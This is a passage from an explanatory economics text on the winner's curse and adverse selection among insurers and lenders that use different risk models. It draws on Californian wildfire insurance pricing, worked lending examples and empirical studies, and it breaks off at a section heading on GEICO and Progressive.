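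The prices diverged mainly in the riskier classes. Where CoreLogic's score was low, State Farm, Allstate and Nationwide all charged roughly the average cost of wildfire in the class. In the higher classes State Farm still did, but Allstate charged every owner about the wildfire cost of a house at the 90th percentile of risk, which in a class of 100 houses is roughly the tenth riskiest.

Such a high price makes sense if owners of the safer houses in the class are likely to buy elsewhere. The researchers considered a company that knows only the CoreLogic scores and has a rival that charges each house the average expected loss in its one-kilometre square. Among houses with scores between 60 and 70, the average expected loss was $290. A company that charged that amount would lose $86 per customer, and it would need to charge $1,016 to break even. Among houses with scores between 80 and 90, the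 average expected loss was $439 and the break-even price was $5,018. These figures already include a switching cost of $500.

Since Allstate's prices allow for some adverse selection, the gaps in the table do not measure how much money it loses. The houses it wins are riskier than its classes suggest, but its high prices may well cover the extra risk.

Finer pricing can also change how owners behave. Wykle argued that credit scores add expense to car insurance without making anyone drive more carefully. But *The Efficiency and Equity Impacts of Risk Classification in Catastrophe Insurance* (Boomhower and Fowlie, 2025) found that finer wildfire pricing leads more owners to invest in cost-effective protection. Finer pricing also greatly raises the cost of insurance for the most exposed houses and shifts more of the total cost onto poorer households, who tend to face higher wildfire risk.

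### Other explanations for the Californian results

The researchers treated CoreLogic's estimates as the best measure of true risk, but State Farm itself used CoreLogic's wildfire model, along with one from another company, Verisk. State Farm's prices might therefore agree with CoreLogic's estimates even for houses where those estimates are wrong, which would exaggerate State Farm's advantage.

Errors in such models could be large. *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026) compared two prominent modellers' estimates of flood, hurricane and wildfire losses for the same houses. The estimates differed by $322 a year on average, about as much as the average estimate.

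Boomhower and colleagues checked their results using wildfire probabilities from the US Forest Service. With these probabilities, the dollar gap between the houses won by Allstate and by State Farm grew from 38% of the average expected loss to about 65%. Allstate's prices still rose with risk more than three times as fast as State Farm's. The Forest Service does not intend its map for judging single houses and assumes that all houses are equally vulnerable once a fire arrives. Still, the check shows that the pattern does not depend on CoreLogic's wildfire model. Actual claims would provide a better test, but wildfires are too infrequent for claims to reveal the risk of an individual house.

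Allstate might also charge more than State Farm because a bad fire year would hurt it more. An insurer whose other business is unlikely to suffer in the same year needs less extra capital for wildfire. In the researchers' calculations, an insurer with a tenth of the market in high-risk areas and no hurricane business to spread its risks would need 48 cents on top of each extra dollar of expected wildfire loss. That would justify a price rise of $1.48, about half of Allstate's $2.87. Allstate and State Farm also looked alike on the available measures. In 2022 their loss ratios were 63% and 60%, and each earned about 4% of its premiums in Florida, where hurricane risk is high.

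Capital became more expensive for insurers generally. In *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, Keys and Mulder (2024) used mortgage payments to infer more than 74 million home insurance premiums from 2014 to 2024. They found that the effect of disaster risk on premiums had doubled, and that a repricing of catastrophe risk in capital markets had sped up the change. Higher capital costs could make every insurer's prices rise more steeply with risk, but they would explain the difference between Allstate and State Farm only if Allstate's costs had risen much more than State Farm's.

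Some insurers may simply dislike uncertainty more than others. In *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, Heitfield (2026) compared seven hurricane models and found strong evidence of a link between the models' uncertainty and insurance premiums. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues measured disagreement between two modellers and found little association between that disagreement and premiums.

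This explanation fits the Californian prices only if State Farm is much less averse to uncertainty than its rivals. The two explanations also overlap. When estimates of a house's risk vary widely, the company with the lowest price is more likely to have underestimated it, so an insurer may charge extra for uncertain risks because it fears the winner's curse.

Brand preference is a less convincing explanation for the prices. A popular company can charge more, but it would normally do so for safe and risky houses alike. Allstate's extra charge for wildfire appeared mainly in the riskier classes. Preferences matter more for the simulated competition, which assumes that every owner is equally attached to their current insurer and otherwise cares only about price. The California data did not include owners' choices of insurer, so researchers could not use them to estimate preferences, as they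 did with drivers' choices in Rome.

Regulation probably narrows the price differences. A Californian insurer that asks for an average increase above 6.9% is more likely to face a costly public hearing, and requests between 2008 and 2023 clustered at that figure. This pressure would tend to hold prices down in the riskiest classes, making Allstate's prices rise less steeply with risk than they otherwise would. State Farm operated under the same rules, and its prices kept up with expected wildfire costs in all but the very riskiest classes.

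Regulation also makes the simulation's results harder to interpret. Limits on prices can lead insurers to stop accepting new customers. In 2021 Allstate was not offering new policies for most houses with scores above 30, so some of the owners it won in the simulation could not have bought a policy from it unless they were already customers. Companies also update their prices at different times, since each change needs the regulator's approval. The simulation used the latest filings available in 2021, but AAA Southern California's had a 2015 filing number, while State Farm's was from 2021. Some of the 75% gap between those two companies may come from the age of AAA's prices rather than its coarser classes.

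## The winner's curse in lending

A borrower who defaults can cost a lender most of the loan, while one who repays brings in only a few percent in interest. A lender can therefore tolerate few defaults, so it rejects many applicants whom an insurer might simply charge more. Those applicants can try another lender, which may not know about the refusal. A better-informed rival can therefore harm a lender both by winning good borrowers with lower rates, as insurer B did with safe drivers, and by rejecting applicants who then apply to that lender.

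### Lending as an auction

Economists often treat competition for a borrower as an auction in which the lowest interest rate wins. It resembles a common-value auction, where the prize is worth about the same to every bidder but each bidder estimates its value with some error. A person who would repay one bank would usually repay another, so when banks offer different rates, it is often because they estimate the risk differently. The comparison is imperfect because banks also pay different amounts for their funds.

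The winner of such an auction probably had the highest estimate of the prize, and so probably overestimated it, as *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) explains. A sensible bidder considers what the prize is likely to be worth if her bid wins, and bids less, but many people don't. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01, according to a review cited in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). Construction managers who bid for contracts at work did no better in the laboratory than students. Language models make the same mistake. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the average winner of a sealed-bid auction lost money, and the loss more than doubled as the number of bidders rose from four to seven.

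The lender that wins a borrower tends to be the one with the most optimistic view of that borrower. A lender that understands this can avoid losses by charging more or refusing more applicants, but the borrowers it wins will still tend to be riskier than its own assessment suggests. *The Winner's Curse in an Online Lending Market* (Carmichael, 2017) notes that the pattern should therefore appear in loan data however lenders respond.

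### A loan officer and a better model

Suppose 1,000 people each apply for a one-year loan of €1,000, and 100 of them would default and repay nothing. A loan officer approves 90% of the good applicants and 50% of the bad ones. She lends to 810 good borrowers and 50 bad ones, so 5.8% of her loans default. If funds cost 3%, her bank breaks even at an interest rate of 9.4%.

A rival then acquires a model that approves 95% of the good applicants and 10% of the bad ones. Only 1.2% of the people it approves would default, so the rival breaks even at an interest rate of 4.2%. It undercuts the officer's bank on everyone it approves, and they all accept. The rival has now taken nearly all the good applicants, leaving the officer with 45 good ones and 90 bad ones. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, she approves 90% of these good applicants and half of the bad ones, and 53% of her loans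 now default.

To price a loan correctly, her bank needs the probability of default among borrowers who both pass her assessment and accept the bank's offer. Let *d* be the share of all applicants who would default. Let *b* and *g* be the shares of bad and good applicants that she approves, and let *v* and *w* be the shares of those approved bad and good applicants who take the loan. Then, by Bayes' rule:

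P(default | approved and accepted) = (*d* × *b* × *v*) / (*d* × *b* × *v* + (1 − *d*) × *g* × *w*)

Without the rival, everyone she approves takes the loan, so *v* and *w* are both 1 and the formula gives 5.8%. With the rival, *v* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.05, so the formula gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0405), or 53%. Among the applicants she approves, a bad one is now 18 times as likely as a good one to take her loan, which multiplies her odds of a default by 18.

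Borrowers who don't compare offers protect her bank. If only half of all borrowers compare offers and the rest take hers, about 10% of her loans default.

| Case | Good loans | Bad loans | Default rate | Break-even interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 810 | 50 | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| Rival with the model, everyone shops | 40.5 | 45 | 53% | 117% |
| Rival with the model, half shop | 425 | 47.5 | 10% | 14.5% |

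Even in the last case, a bank that kept charging 9.4% would lose about €22,000 on 473 loans. If it raised its rate to 14.5%, more borrowers would have a reason to shop around, as in the insurance spiral.

A more accurate lender also faces a winner's curse when a rival undercuts it, but a much smaller one. If the officer's bank took everyone she approved, and the model then screened the people she had refused, 5.5% of the loans it approved would default. That is worse than the model's usual 1.2%, but far better than the officer's 53%.

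The officer and the model may make some of the same mistakes, because they may read the same credit report. Suppose first that the rival is no more accurate than the officer, approving 90% of good applicants and 50% of bad ones, but undercuts her. If half the borrowers shop and the two lenders judge independently, 7.8% of her loans default. If the lenders always agree on half the applicants and judge the rest independently, the default rate falls to 6.8%. If they agree on every applicant, it returns to 5.8%, because she also refuses everyone the rival refuses.

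Shared mistakes give her little protection against the better model. Even if her mistakes overlapped with the model's as much as possible, so that she approved all 10 bad applicants it approves and refused all 45 good ones it refuses, she would still approve 40 bad applicants it had refused. With half the borrowers shopping, her default rate would stay at 10%. Correlation reduces the harm from lenders making different mistakes, but it cannot make up for her lower accuracy.

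### Why the less-informed lender varies its offers

If the officer's bank cuts its rate to win back good borrowers, and the rival can predict the new rate, the rival can offer a slightly lower rate to the applicants it wants and leave the others. *Competitive bidding and proprietary information* (Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber, 1983) studies auctions in which one bidder knows more than the rest about the prize. The main result, given in an earlier discussion paper of the same title, is that the less-informed bidders earn nothing on average in equilibrium, where no bidder could do better by changing only its own strategy.

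Suppose lender X knows which of 1,000 applicants will repay, lender Y knows only that 900 of them will, and nobody will pay more than 30% interest. If Y always offers 20%, X offers 19.9% to the 900 who will repay, and Y lends only to the 100 who won't. If Y never lends, X charges 30%, and Y could make money by offering 29%. Neither a fixed rate nor permanent withdrawal is stable, so Y has to make offers that X cannot predict.

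In equilibrium, Y refuses 42% of applicants at random and offers the others various rates between 14.4% and 30%. X charges 42% of the good borrowers the full 30% and offers the rest lower rates, also at random. If Y offers 20%, X's rate is higher for 67% of the good applicants, so Y wins 606 of them and earns €170 on each. That comes to €103,000, which equals Y's loss on the 100 bad borrowers. Y also breaks even at every other rate it might choose, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. X earns €103,000 in total.

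Real lenders don't set their rates at random, but unannounced discounts or changes in lending criteria could have a similar effect. The result also doesn't require one lender to know everything. Chu and Wei (2024), in *Fintech Lending and Credit Market Competition*, analysed two lenders with imperfect tests whose errors are independent. When one test is much better, the lender with the worse test sometimes refuses applicants who pass its own test, and earns nothing on average. When the tests are close in accuracy, each lender makes an offer to everyone who passes its test and both earn a profit, so a lender can be somewhat less accurate than its rival and stay in business.

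### Rejected applicants and shared scores

The winner's curse can also arise between equally accurate lenders. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, considered banks that each use their own imperfect test. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, and the less creditworthy the average borrower becomes. If every bank is as accurate as the loan officer, and rejected applicants keep applying until a bank lends to them or none are left, 5.8% of loans default with one bank, 7.8% with two, and 9.7% with five. That is close to the 10% that would default if no bank tested applicants. Broecker also found that if all banks charged the same rate, any bank could improve its mix of borrowers by charging slightly less.

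Banks can prevent much of this by using the same score. Shaffer (1997) pointed out in *The Winner's Curse in Banking* that if every bank relies on a "common filter", an applicant rejected by one bank will be rejected by all of them. In his example, 20 banks judge applicants independently and each is right 90% of the time, so a bad applicant who tries all 20 has an 88% chance of getting a loan. A shared score that was right only 53% of the time would produce the same rate of loan losses.

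Profits depend on more than loan losses, however, and a poor shared score also turns away many good borrowers. In one of Shaffer's examples, 80% of applicants are good, bad borrowers repay half of what they owe on average, and the interest rate is 10%. A shared score would then need 53.5% accuracy to match the profits from independent judgment. It would need 89.7% if 90% of applicants were good and bad borrowers repaid 80%. Shaffer concluded that shared scores should be most attractive in recessions and in markets with many lenders, such as credit cards.

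The argument rests on comparing a market in which every bank uses the shared score with one in which none does. Banks as a group may be better off with a shared score, even one less accurate than their own loan officers, but that doesn't give an individual bank a reason to abandon better judgment. If 19 banks relied on a score that was right 53% of the time, the twentieth could keep its 90% accurate loan officers and find plenty of good borrowers among the people the others had refused.

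Lenders may come to share a score without planning to. Siciliani and Eccles assume that both lenders in their model receive the same signal if they both invest in advanced screening, perhaps because they buy data or algorithms from the same suppliers. They also consider credit reports that record unsuccessful applications. With such a record, the loan officer in the example would know that the model had rejected an applicant, and that the applicant therefore had a 53% chance of default even after passing her own assessment. She could then decline the loan instead of lending at 9.4%.

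### Better analysis and wider access

Technology can increase one lender's advantage or reduce it. Hauswald and Marquez (2003), in *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition*, found that when a lender becomes better at processing information, interest rates and bank profits rise. When information becomes easier for competitors to obtain, interest rates fall, and so do the returns from screening borrowers.

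| What the lenders know | X's expected profit | Share of approved borrowers whom X charges 30% |
|---|---|---|
| X is right about 90% of good and bad applicants, Y knows only the average | €82,400 | 33% |
| X is right about everyone, Y knows only the average | €103,000 | 42% |
| X is right about everyone, Y can identify half of the bad applicants | €51,500 | 21% |

When X's test improves, Y faces a worse mix of borrowers and competes less aggressively, so X can charge more. When Y can reject half of the bad applicants, it can offer rates as low as 8.7%, and X has to respond. If one lender adopts a more accurate model, good borrowers may therefore pay more, even though that lender makes fewer mistakes. How much borrowers benefit depends on how much the other lenders know.

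### What another lender's rejection predicts

Researchers need to know how several lenders treated the same applicant to observe the winner's curse directly. Lenders rarely publish refusals, but Lending Club and Prosper, the two largest American online platforms for loans funded by investors, released unusually detailed data. Carmichael used loans from 2009 to 2013 to find Prosper borrowers whom Lending Club had rejected. The records contained no names, so Carmichael matched people by date of application, town and length of employment, keeping only towns with few applications. This produced 192 matches. When Carmichael shifted the dates by about a month, which should have left no genuine matches, only about four remained.

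Prosper borrowers whom Lending Club had rejected were twice as likely to default as other Prosper borrowers with the same interest rate, term and loan amount. That comparison used only 193 observations, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.2 to 3.1 times. Other methods gave estimates of 1.8 and 2.2. At 2.2 times, the extra defaults would turn an expected return of 7% on a typical Prosper loan into a loss of 6%.

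But only 2% to 3% of Prosper's borrowers had been turned down by Lending Club. Carmichael estimated that these borrowers reduced Prosper's expected annual return by 0.25% across all loans, and by 2.5% on loans with interest rates of around 30%. The estimate counts rejections by only one competitor. Each rejection also had a much weaker effect than in the loan officer example, where a rejection by the model multiplied the odds of default by 18. Neither platform seems to have had nearly as large an advantage over the other as the model had in that example.

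The curse also worked in the other direction. Lending Club borrowers with a cancelled application at Prosper were 75% more likely to default than other Lending Club borrowers, after a correction for false matches. Prosper often cancelled applications because it could not verify the applicants' documents, so part of this difference may come from better checking rather than better prediction.

Competing offers also contained information about default risk. The risk of default on the Lending Club loan was 2.3% higher for each percentage point by which Prosper's rate exceeded Lending Club's, and about 2% higher for each $1,000 by which Prosper's offer was smaller. Almost everyone who withdrew from Prosper and borrowed from Lending Club received a larger loan there. A larger debt is harder to repay, so the second result may not come entirely from differences in information.

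Both platforms set their rates by algorithm alone, so the study shows that the winner's curse persists when competing lenders both use models, but not whether a model outperforms a credit officer. Carmichael attributes the differences between the platforms to factors such as their algorithms, past data and choice of credit bureau.

### A lender that knows how the house was built

A lender can also gain an advantage from the people it works with. Stroebel (2016), in *Asymmetric Information about Collateral Values*, studied new houses in Arizona, where many property developers own a mortgage lender. A developer knows which crews worked on which houses and may know which foundations they laid badly. Its lender's loan officers often work in the next office and may learn about these defects, while the houses look much the same to other lenders.

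Stroebel first compared 30,398 houses that their original buyers later resold. Those financed by the developer's lender gained about 0.4 percentage points more in value each year than similar houses in the same development financed by other lenders. The developer's lender also had over 40% fewer foreclosures.

The difference in value probably did not arise because more careful owners chose the developer's lender. It persisted after the first owners sold, and no lender could have known who the second owners would be. Stroebel also found no sign in building permits that the two groups of owners had maintained their houses differently. The gap in annual returns rose to about one percentage point on clay soil that swells when wet, where a bad foundation does more damage. Houses whose buyers had been refused by the developer's lender had particularly low returns, while refusals by other lenders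 did not predict a house's value.

The other lenders protected themselves by charging more. Their rates were 0.10 percentage points higher when they competed with a developer's lender, about the same increase a borrower faces for putting down 20% instead of 25%. The difference was 0.23 points for houses on clay soil and almost 0.5 points for borrowers with deposits below 3%, whose lenders have the most to lose if the house falls in value. The other lenders kept about a quarter of the market despite knowing less than the developers' lenders.

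Here lenders that lacked local knowledge suffered from the winner's curse, no matter how well they scored borrowers' credit. Stroebel notes that better scoring and wider sharing of borrowers' records would not remove this disadvantage, because the information these lenders lacked was about the house.

### Markets with more banks

Other studies look for the effect Broecker described by using the number of banks in an area. According to Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets*, the chief financial officer of a new bank once told Shaffer that "every deadbeat in town lines up" when a new bank opens. Shaffer tested this with about 475,000 quarterly records from American banks between 1986 and 1995. He measured charge-offs, the loans a bank writes off as losses, as a share of its lending. New banks had low charge-offs in their first year, but in years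 three to six their rate was roughly double that of older banks, and it stayed well above normal until year nine.

Shaffer thought inexperience was an unlikely explanation, since regulators require new banks to hire experienced managers. But a new bank's loans are new, and borrowers often take time to default. That could explain the low initial losses and some of the later increase, even if the bank had attracted ordinary applicants.

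He also compared nearly 3,000 established banks in more than 300 metropolitan areas in 1990. Charge-off rates were higher in areas with more banks. Going from five banks to six was associated with an increase of 0.027 percentage points, compared with an average rate of about 1%. The number of banks and the other local characteristics together explained less than 2% of the variation. More competition might also have led banks to relax their standards, which would raise losses even without adverse selection between lenders.

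Beyhaghi and colleagues had better information about what banks believed, because their data included each bank's own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. The data came from confidential records of 21,924 loans of at least $1 million that 23 large American banking groups made to private companies between 2014 and 2019. The banks' estimates predicted later defaults, and interest rates added no significant information beyond them.

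In counties with more banks, borrowers were riskier and interest rates were higher, even among companies that looked similar on paper. Each additional bank was associated with an increase of 0.011 percentage points in the estimated probability of default, which averaged 1.34%, and 0.012 points in the interest rate. Six more banks would add about 0.07 points to the rate, compared with an average margin of roughly 1.5 points over a benchmark rate. Estimated default risk rose throughout, but interest rates fell as the first few banks entered and rose only once there were many, which suggests that ordinary competition mattered more at first.

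The pattern was strong for companies with fewer tangible assets, whose value is harder for outsiders to judge, but absent for companies with more tangible assets and for publicly traded companies. Firms that stayed with their existing bank paid 0.09 points more than firms of similar estimated risk that switched. This fits the theory, because a new bank might wonder why the old one didn't keep a good customer.

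Because banks may open more offices where companies want to borrow, the researchers used a rule that in 2016 made lending more expensive for the largest global banks. These banks then cut back for reasons unrelated to their borrowers, so a refusal from one of them became a weaker sign of trouble. Interest rates and estimated default risk both fell afterwards in counties where more of these banks had operated. Under ordinary competition, rates would be expected to rise when there are fewer lenders. In *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, Fracassi advises strong small companies to consider places with few banks, and companies that everyone has rejected to go where there are many.

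Both studies contain hints that shared credit scores weaken the winner's curse. In Shaffer's data, more banks meant higher charge-offs on commercial loans, but the effect on consumer loans was not significant. Beyhaghi and colleagues note that earlier research, which had not found higher interest rates in markets with more banks, covered many small businesses whose owners had a credit score available to every lender. The companies in their own sample have no equivalent score. These comparisons are only suggestive because the loans differ in other ways. For example, credit cards have a national market, so the number of local banks may be a poor measure of how many lenders an applicant can try.

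Darmouni (2020), in *Informational Frictions and the Credit Crunch*, studied companies that lost their lender in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Banks use private information when they decide which borrowers to drop, so a company looking for a new lender is a worse risk than average. Darmouni estimated that this effect was too small to explain the collapse in large American corporate loans made by groups of banks.

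### Why a better-informed lender may charge less

In the example of X and Y, the better-informed lender often charges the maximum rate. Large American banks instead charge less in the industries they know best. *Information-Based Pricing in Specialized Lending* (Blickle, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a bank as specialised in an industry if that industry's share of the bank's loans is more than four percentage points above the industry's share of all banks' loans. These banks charged about 0.4 percentage points less in their specialised industries than in other industries, and fewer of their specialised loans went bad.

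The paper explains this with a more detailed signal. X can sort applicants only into good and bad, so it has no reason to offer one good borrower a better rate than another. In the paper's model, both banks run a basic test, and the specialised bank also learns how promising each borrower is. It offers its lowest rates to the best borrowers, whom it most wants to win, and refuses the worst. A specialised bank might also charge less because it can monitor companies in a familiar industry more cheaply, although the pattern persisted in the paper's stricter statistical comparisons.

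The data, like the Rome contracts, include only accepted offers, so a bank may quote high rates to many applicants and still have a low average rate on its books. Average rates are also hard to interpret in Black's (2008) model, where a company's existing bank competes with an outsider. The outsider lends to more bad companies, yet its average rate can be higher or lower than the existing bank's. Loan performance is therefore better evidence than interest rates of which lender judges risk more accurately.

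## Adopt, charge more or withdraw: what the less accurate firm does

An insurer or lender losing its low-risk customers to a better-informed rival can buy or build a better model. It can also raise its prices, stop accepting customers in the riskiest groups, rely on customers who rarely compare offers, or keep its costs low enough to afford worse risks, as some of the less precise car insurers in Rome seem to do. Competition forces a firm to adopt a better model only if each of these alternatives would leave it worse off than paying for the model.

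Adopting a better model can be expensive. Boomhower and colleagues report that a leading wildfire model costs an insurer millions of dollars a year to license. The insurer must also hire people to run it, train its agents and get the regulator's approval. In California it can't copy a competitor's approved prices, because it has to justify its own.

### How uninformed insurers can break even

The same researchers built a model of a market in which only one insurer adopts. Suppose 1,000 houses look alike to every insurer, but their expected losses range evenly from zero to $1,000 a year. Every owner needs insurance, and competition holds the price at the average cost of $500. One large insurer covers 150 of the houses and several smaller ones cover the other 850, and both groups of houses have the same mix of risks. Owners have a switching cost of $100, so they change insurers only if they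 save more than that. The large insurer then buys software that predicts each house's expected loss exactly.

For each level of risk, the large insurer can charge just over $100 less than its rivals and win every customer, or charge $100 more and keep only the customers it already has. If a house has almost no risk, the low price earns about $400 from every owner, while the high price earns about $600 from 15% of them, so the insurer undercuts. Above an expected loss of $365, the high price earns more. Above $600, the insurer would lose money even at the high price, so it refuses the customer.

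The smaller insurers now have 600 houses that cost $694 on average. At a price of $500 they lose about $116,000 a year between them. If they raise their price to $694, the large insurer can raise its own prices and still take more houses from them, and the average cost of the remaining houses rises to $788. Another round takes it to $833. The increases get smaller and stop at $869, where the smaller insurers break even. The general formula for their price is:

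price = *l\** − *δ* × √((1 + 3*α*) / (1 − *α*))

Here *l\** is the highest expected loss, *δ* is the switching cost, and *α* is the large insurer's original market share.

| Expected loss | Large insurer | Smaller insurers |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $734 | Charges $769 and insures all 734 houses | Insure none |
| $734 to $969 | Charges $969 and keeps its own 35 houses | Charge $869 and insure 200 houses |
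| $969 to $1,000 | Refuses to insure | Charge $869 and insure 31 houses |

The smaller insurers earn about $18 on each of their 200 medium-risk houses and lose about $115 on each of the 31 riskiest. They can stay in business without the software, but their share of the market falls from 85% to 23%.

The change raises the average price owners pay from $500 to $800, which gives the large insurer a profit of about $300,000 before the cost of the software. Even the safest owners pay $769, because only one company can recognise them and it has no reason to charge much less than its uninformed rivals. Boomhower and colleagues expect that prices would move closer to expected losses if several well-informed insurers competed.

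Loyal customers help the smaller insurers considerably. If the switching cost were $300 instead of $100, they would break even at $608 and keep 69% of the houses. The formula holds only if the average expected loss divided by the switching cost is greater than (1 + *α*) / (1 − *α*). In the example, the ratio is 5 and the threshold is 1.35, so the condition fails once the switching cost exceeds about $370. Above that level, the large insurer would need such a big discount to attract even the safest owners that it might do better to charge its existing customers more.

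The software also has to be accurate enough, because a small advantage in prediction may cause no adverse selection. In another version of the model, the software only sorts houses into a safer half and a riskier half. The smaller insurers must charge $750 if it never makes a mistake and $650 if it is right 80% of the time. If its accuracy is below about 62%, the large insurer would earn more by not trying to win its rivals' customers.

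Because losses in the example are spread evenly, the smaller insurers never need to charge more than twice the original price. In reality, a few houses have a very high wildfire risk, which helps explain why break-even prices rose much further in the Californian simulation.

### Why some insurers do not buy the model

The large insurer will buy the software if its share of the fixed cost is less than the $300,000 it gains. A second buyer would gain less, because it would have to compete with the first for the safe houses. A smaller insurer that does nothing breaks even, so it has no continuing loss to avoid by buying. It would buy only if it expected enough extra profit to cover the fixed cost. If that cost is high, only one insurer might buy the software.

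Boomhower and colleagues suggest that the largest companies have the most to gain, but their model supports this only for some switching costs. At the example's switching cost of $100, increasing the large insurer's original share from 15% to 20% reduces the value of the software from $300,000 to $293,000, because there are fewer customers left to take. At a switching cost of $300, the same increase raises the value from $79,000 to $83,000. At a 15% share, an increase in share raises the value only if the switching cost is between about $277 and $370.

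There is a simpler reason for a large company to buy. A licence that costs $3 million a year adds $30 per policy for an insurer with 100,000 policies in fire-prone areas, and $300 for one with 10,000. Market shares in California in 2020 broadly fit this explanation:

| Insurer | Share of the state market | Share in the riskiest fifth of zip codes | Variation in wildfire risk captured by its classes |
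|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 18.0% | 18.4% | 82% |
| CSAA | 7.6% | 8.6% | 67% |
| Liberty Mutual | 6.5% | 3.4% | 47% |
| Allstate | 5.8% | 3.3% | 18% |
| USAA | 5.3% | 5.9% | 43% |
| Nationwide | 2.5% | 2.5% | 16% |

Cause and effect could also run the other way. An insurer with finer risk classes can sell in fire-prone areas with less fear of attracting the riskiest houses, so good information may be why it has a large share there.

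Many Californian insurers did eventually adopt wildfire scores. Before 2013, no large insurer in the regulated market used another company's wildfire rating to set prices or decide whom to accept. By 2019, insurers with about 68% of the market used some form of wildfire rating. Competition could explain such fast adoption, but so could the disastrous fires of 2017 and 2018, which would have given even an insurer with no competitors a reason to want better forecasts. Boomhower and Fowlie attribute the move to more sophisticated risk models to rising losses from natural disasters.

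### Closing to new customers

The smaller insurers in the example have to raise their price by 74% to break even. If a regulator stops them, they lose money on every renewal and eventually leave. An insurer may also choose to leave if it thinks any price high enough to cover its costs would attract only the worst risks.

In 2021, Allstate and Nationwide were refusing new policies on most houses with a CoreLogic wildfire score above 30. CoreLogic describes scores below 50 as low, and the average house in the sample scored 52, so the two companies were turning away many houses outside the most dangerous places. State Farm, which sorted houses into much finer classes, accepted far more of the houses with high scores. This is what one would expect if insurers with less information feared being left with the worst houses. But Allstate and Nationwide may also have been less willing to take on wildfire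 risk in general, and the comparison covers only three companies.

Insurers were also dropping existing customers. Until 2019 they cancelled roughly 2% to 3% of home policies a year, but the rate then rose in the most hazardous areas. Many owners turned to California's FAIR Plan, which offers basic cover to people ordinary insurers won't accept. In 2020 it had 2.5% of the state market but 20.4% of the market in the riskiest fifth of zip codes.

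An insurer that withdraws still bears some of the risk of these houses, because insurers divide the FAIR Plan's profits and losses according to their share of the state market. Allstate's share of the whole state was larger than its share of the riskiest areas, so it could end up paying for losses on houses it had refused to insure. To avoid the cost entirely, an insurer would have to shrink across the whole state.

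By 2025, State Farm was limiting new policies too. It had the most finely divided risk classes, so poor information can't fully explain the withdrawals. Boomhower and colleagues mention higher construction costs and liability claims among the other pressures on insurers. According to EMARKETER's *More Californians will soon be priced out of home insurance*, the number of people in the FAIR Plan has nearly doubled since 2023. The plan is raising its premiums by an average of 30% from October 2026, after almost $4 billion in claims from the Palisades and Eaton fires.

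### Lenders that remain unequal

Lenders can differ in accuracy indefinitely, even if they start out the same. Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, a preliminary draft, consider identical lenders that can each pay for more accurate screening. Some borrowers are easy to judge and others are hard. In equilibrium, the lenders choose different levels of accuracy and all earn the same return after paying for it. The following numbers are invented to show how this can happen when every lender needs to earn 5%:

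| Type of lender | Screening cost per €100 lent | Borrowers who repay | Interest rate | Return after screening cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | €1 | 97% | 9.3% | 5% |
| High-tech | €8 | 100% | 13% | 5% |
| No screening | €0 | 80% | 31.3% | 5% |

Traditional lenders serve borrowers who are easy to recognise as reliable, and accept some unreliable ones by mistake. High-tech lenders find reliable borrowers whom the traditional lenders have refused. Lenders that don't screen applicants charge enough to cover frequent defaults, as some credit card companies and loan sharks do. Although these lenders have the worst information, they lend to the reliable borrowers who are hardest to recognise, because no other lender will accept them.

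In this model, accurate lenders benefit from having less accurate competitors. If an accurate lender mistakes a bad risk for a good one, every less accurate lender does too. The less accurate lenders choose their borrowers first, so they take many of these bad risks before the accurate lenders can. In the earlier loan officer example, by contrast, the lenders made independent mistakes.

Farboodi and colleagues also consider what happens when new lenders arrive with AI that makes it cheaper to assess the borrowers who are hardest to judge. The newcomers take good customers from the lenders that don't screen. Those lenders cut their interest rates to keep their money lent out, and earn less than before. They don't adopt the new technology, but only because the model assumes that existing lenders can't change their technology in the short run. The model can explain why a lender would keep using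 an outdated method for a while, but it doesn't show whether competition would eventually make the lender change.

More competition can reduce investment in prediction. Suppose borrowers take out 60,000 loans a year, and a model that costs €1 million a year would save a lender €100 per loan in defaults. If five lenders share the market equally, each makes 12,000 loans and would save €1.2 million, so the model is worth buying. With ten lenders, each would save only €600,000, so none buys it. Yannelis and Zhang (2021) make this argument in a formal model in *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets*. With the cost function in their simulations, doubling the number of lenders raises the ratio of defaulters to good borrowers by about 41%.

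Yannelis and Zhang's main model largely leaves out adverse selection between lenders, since all of them detect the same bad borrowers in equilibrium. A lender might have more reason to buy the software if its competitors' rejected applicants would otherwise come to it. But the paper reports that its results still hold when adverse selection is included, so this added incentive does not necessarily outweigh the fixed cost.

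They tested the theory on American car loans from 2009 to 2020, using a 10% sample of records from the credit bureau TransUnion. Among borrowers with credit scores below 600, interest rates were lower in counties where a few lenders dominated. A large increase in concentration, of two standard deviations, went with rates about one percentage point lower. For borrowers with better scores, the same increase went with rates about one point higher, as would ordinarily be expected when there is less competition. Fewer borrowers fell behind on payments in concentrated counties, whatever their credit score.

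Lenders in these counties were also more likely to buy CreditVision, a TransUnion product with information beyond the usual credit score. This is the most direct evidence that they invested more in screening. However, a lender that screens well may win a large share of its market, so the investment could cause concentration as well as result from it.

More competitors can discourage screening even without a fixed cost. *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness* (Cao and Shi, 2001) analyses banks that decide whether to examine a project before offering a loan. An additional bank makes the winner's curse worse. If screening is cheap, all the banks that make offers are informed, and adding banks can reduce screening so much that fewer banks make offers and the expected interest rate rises. If screening is expensive, enough uninformed banks compete to weaken the winner's curse, and adding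 banks has the opposite effect. In both papers, competition leads some firms to spend less on information because they expect to earn too little from using it.

### GEICO and Progressive

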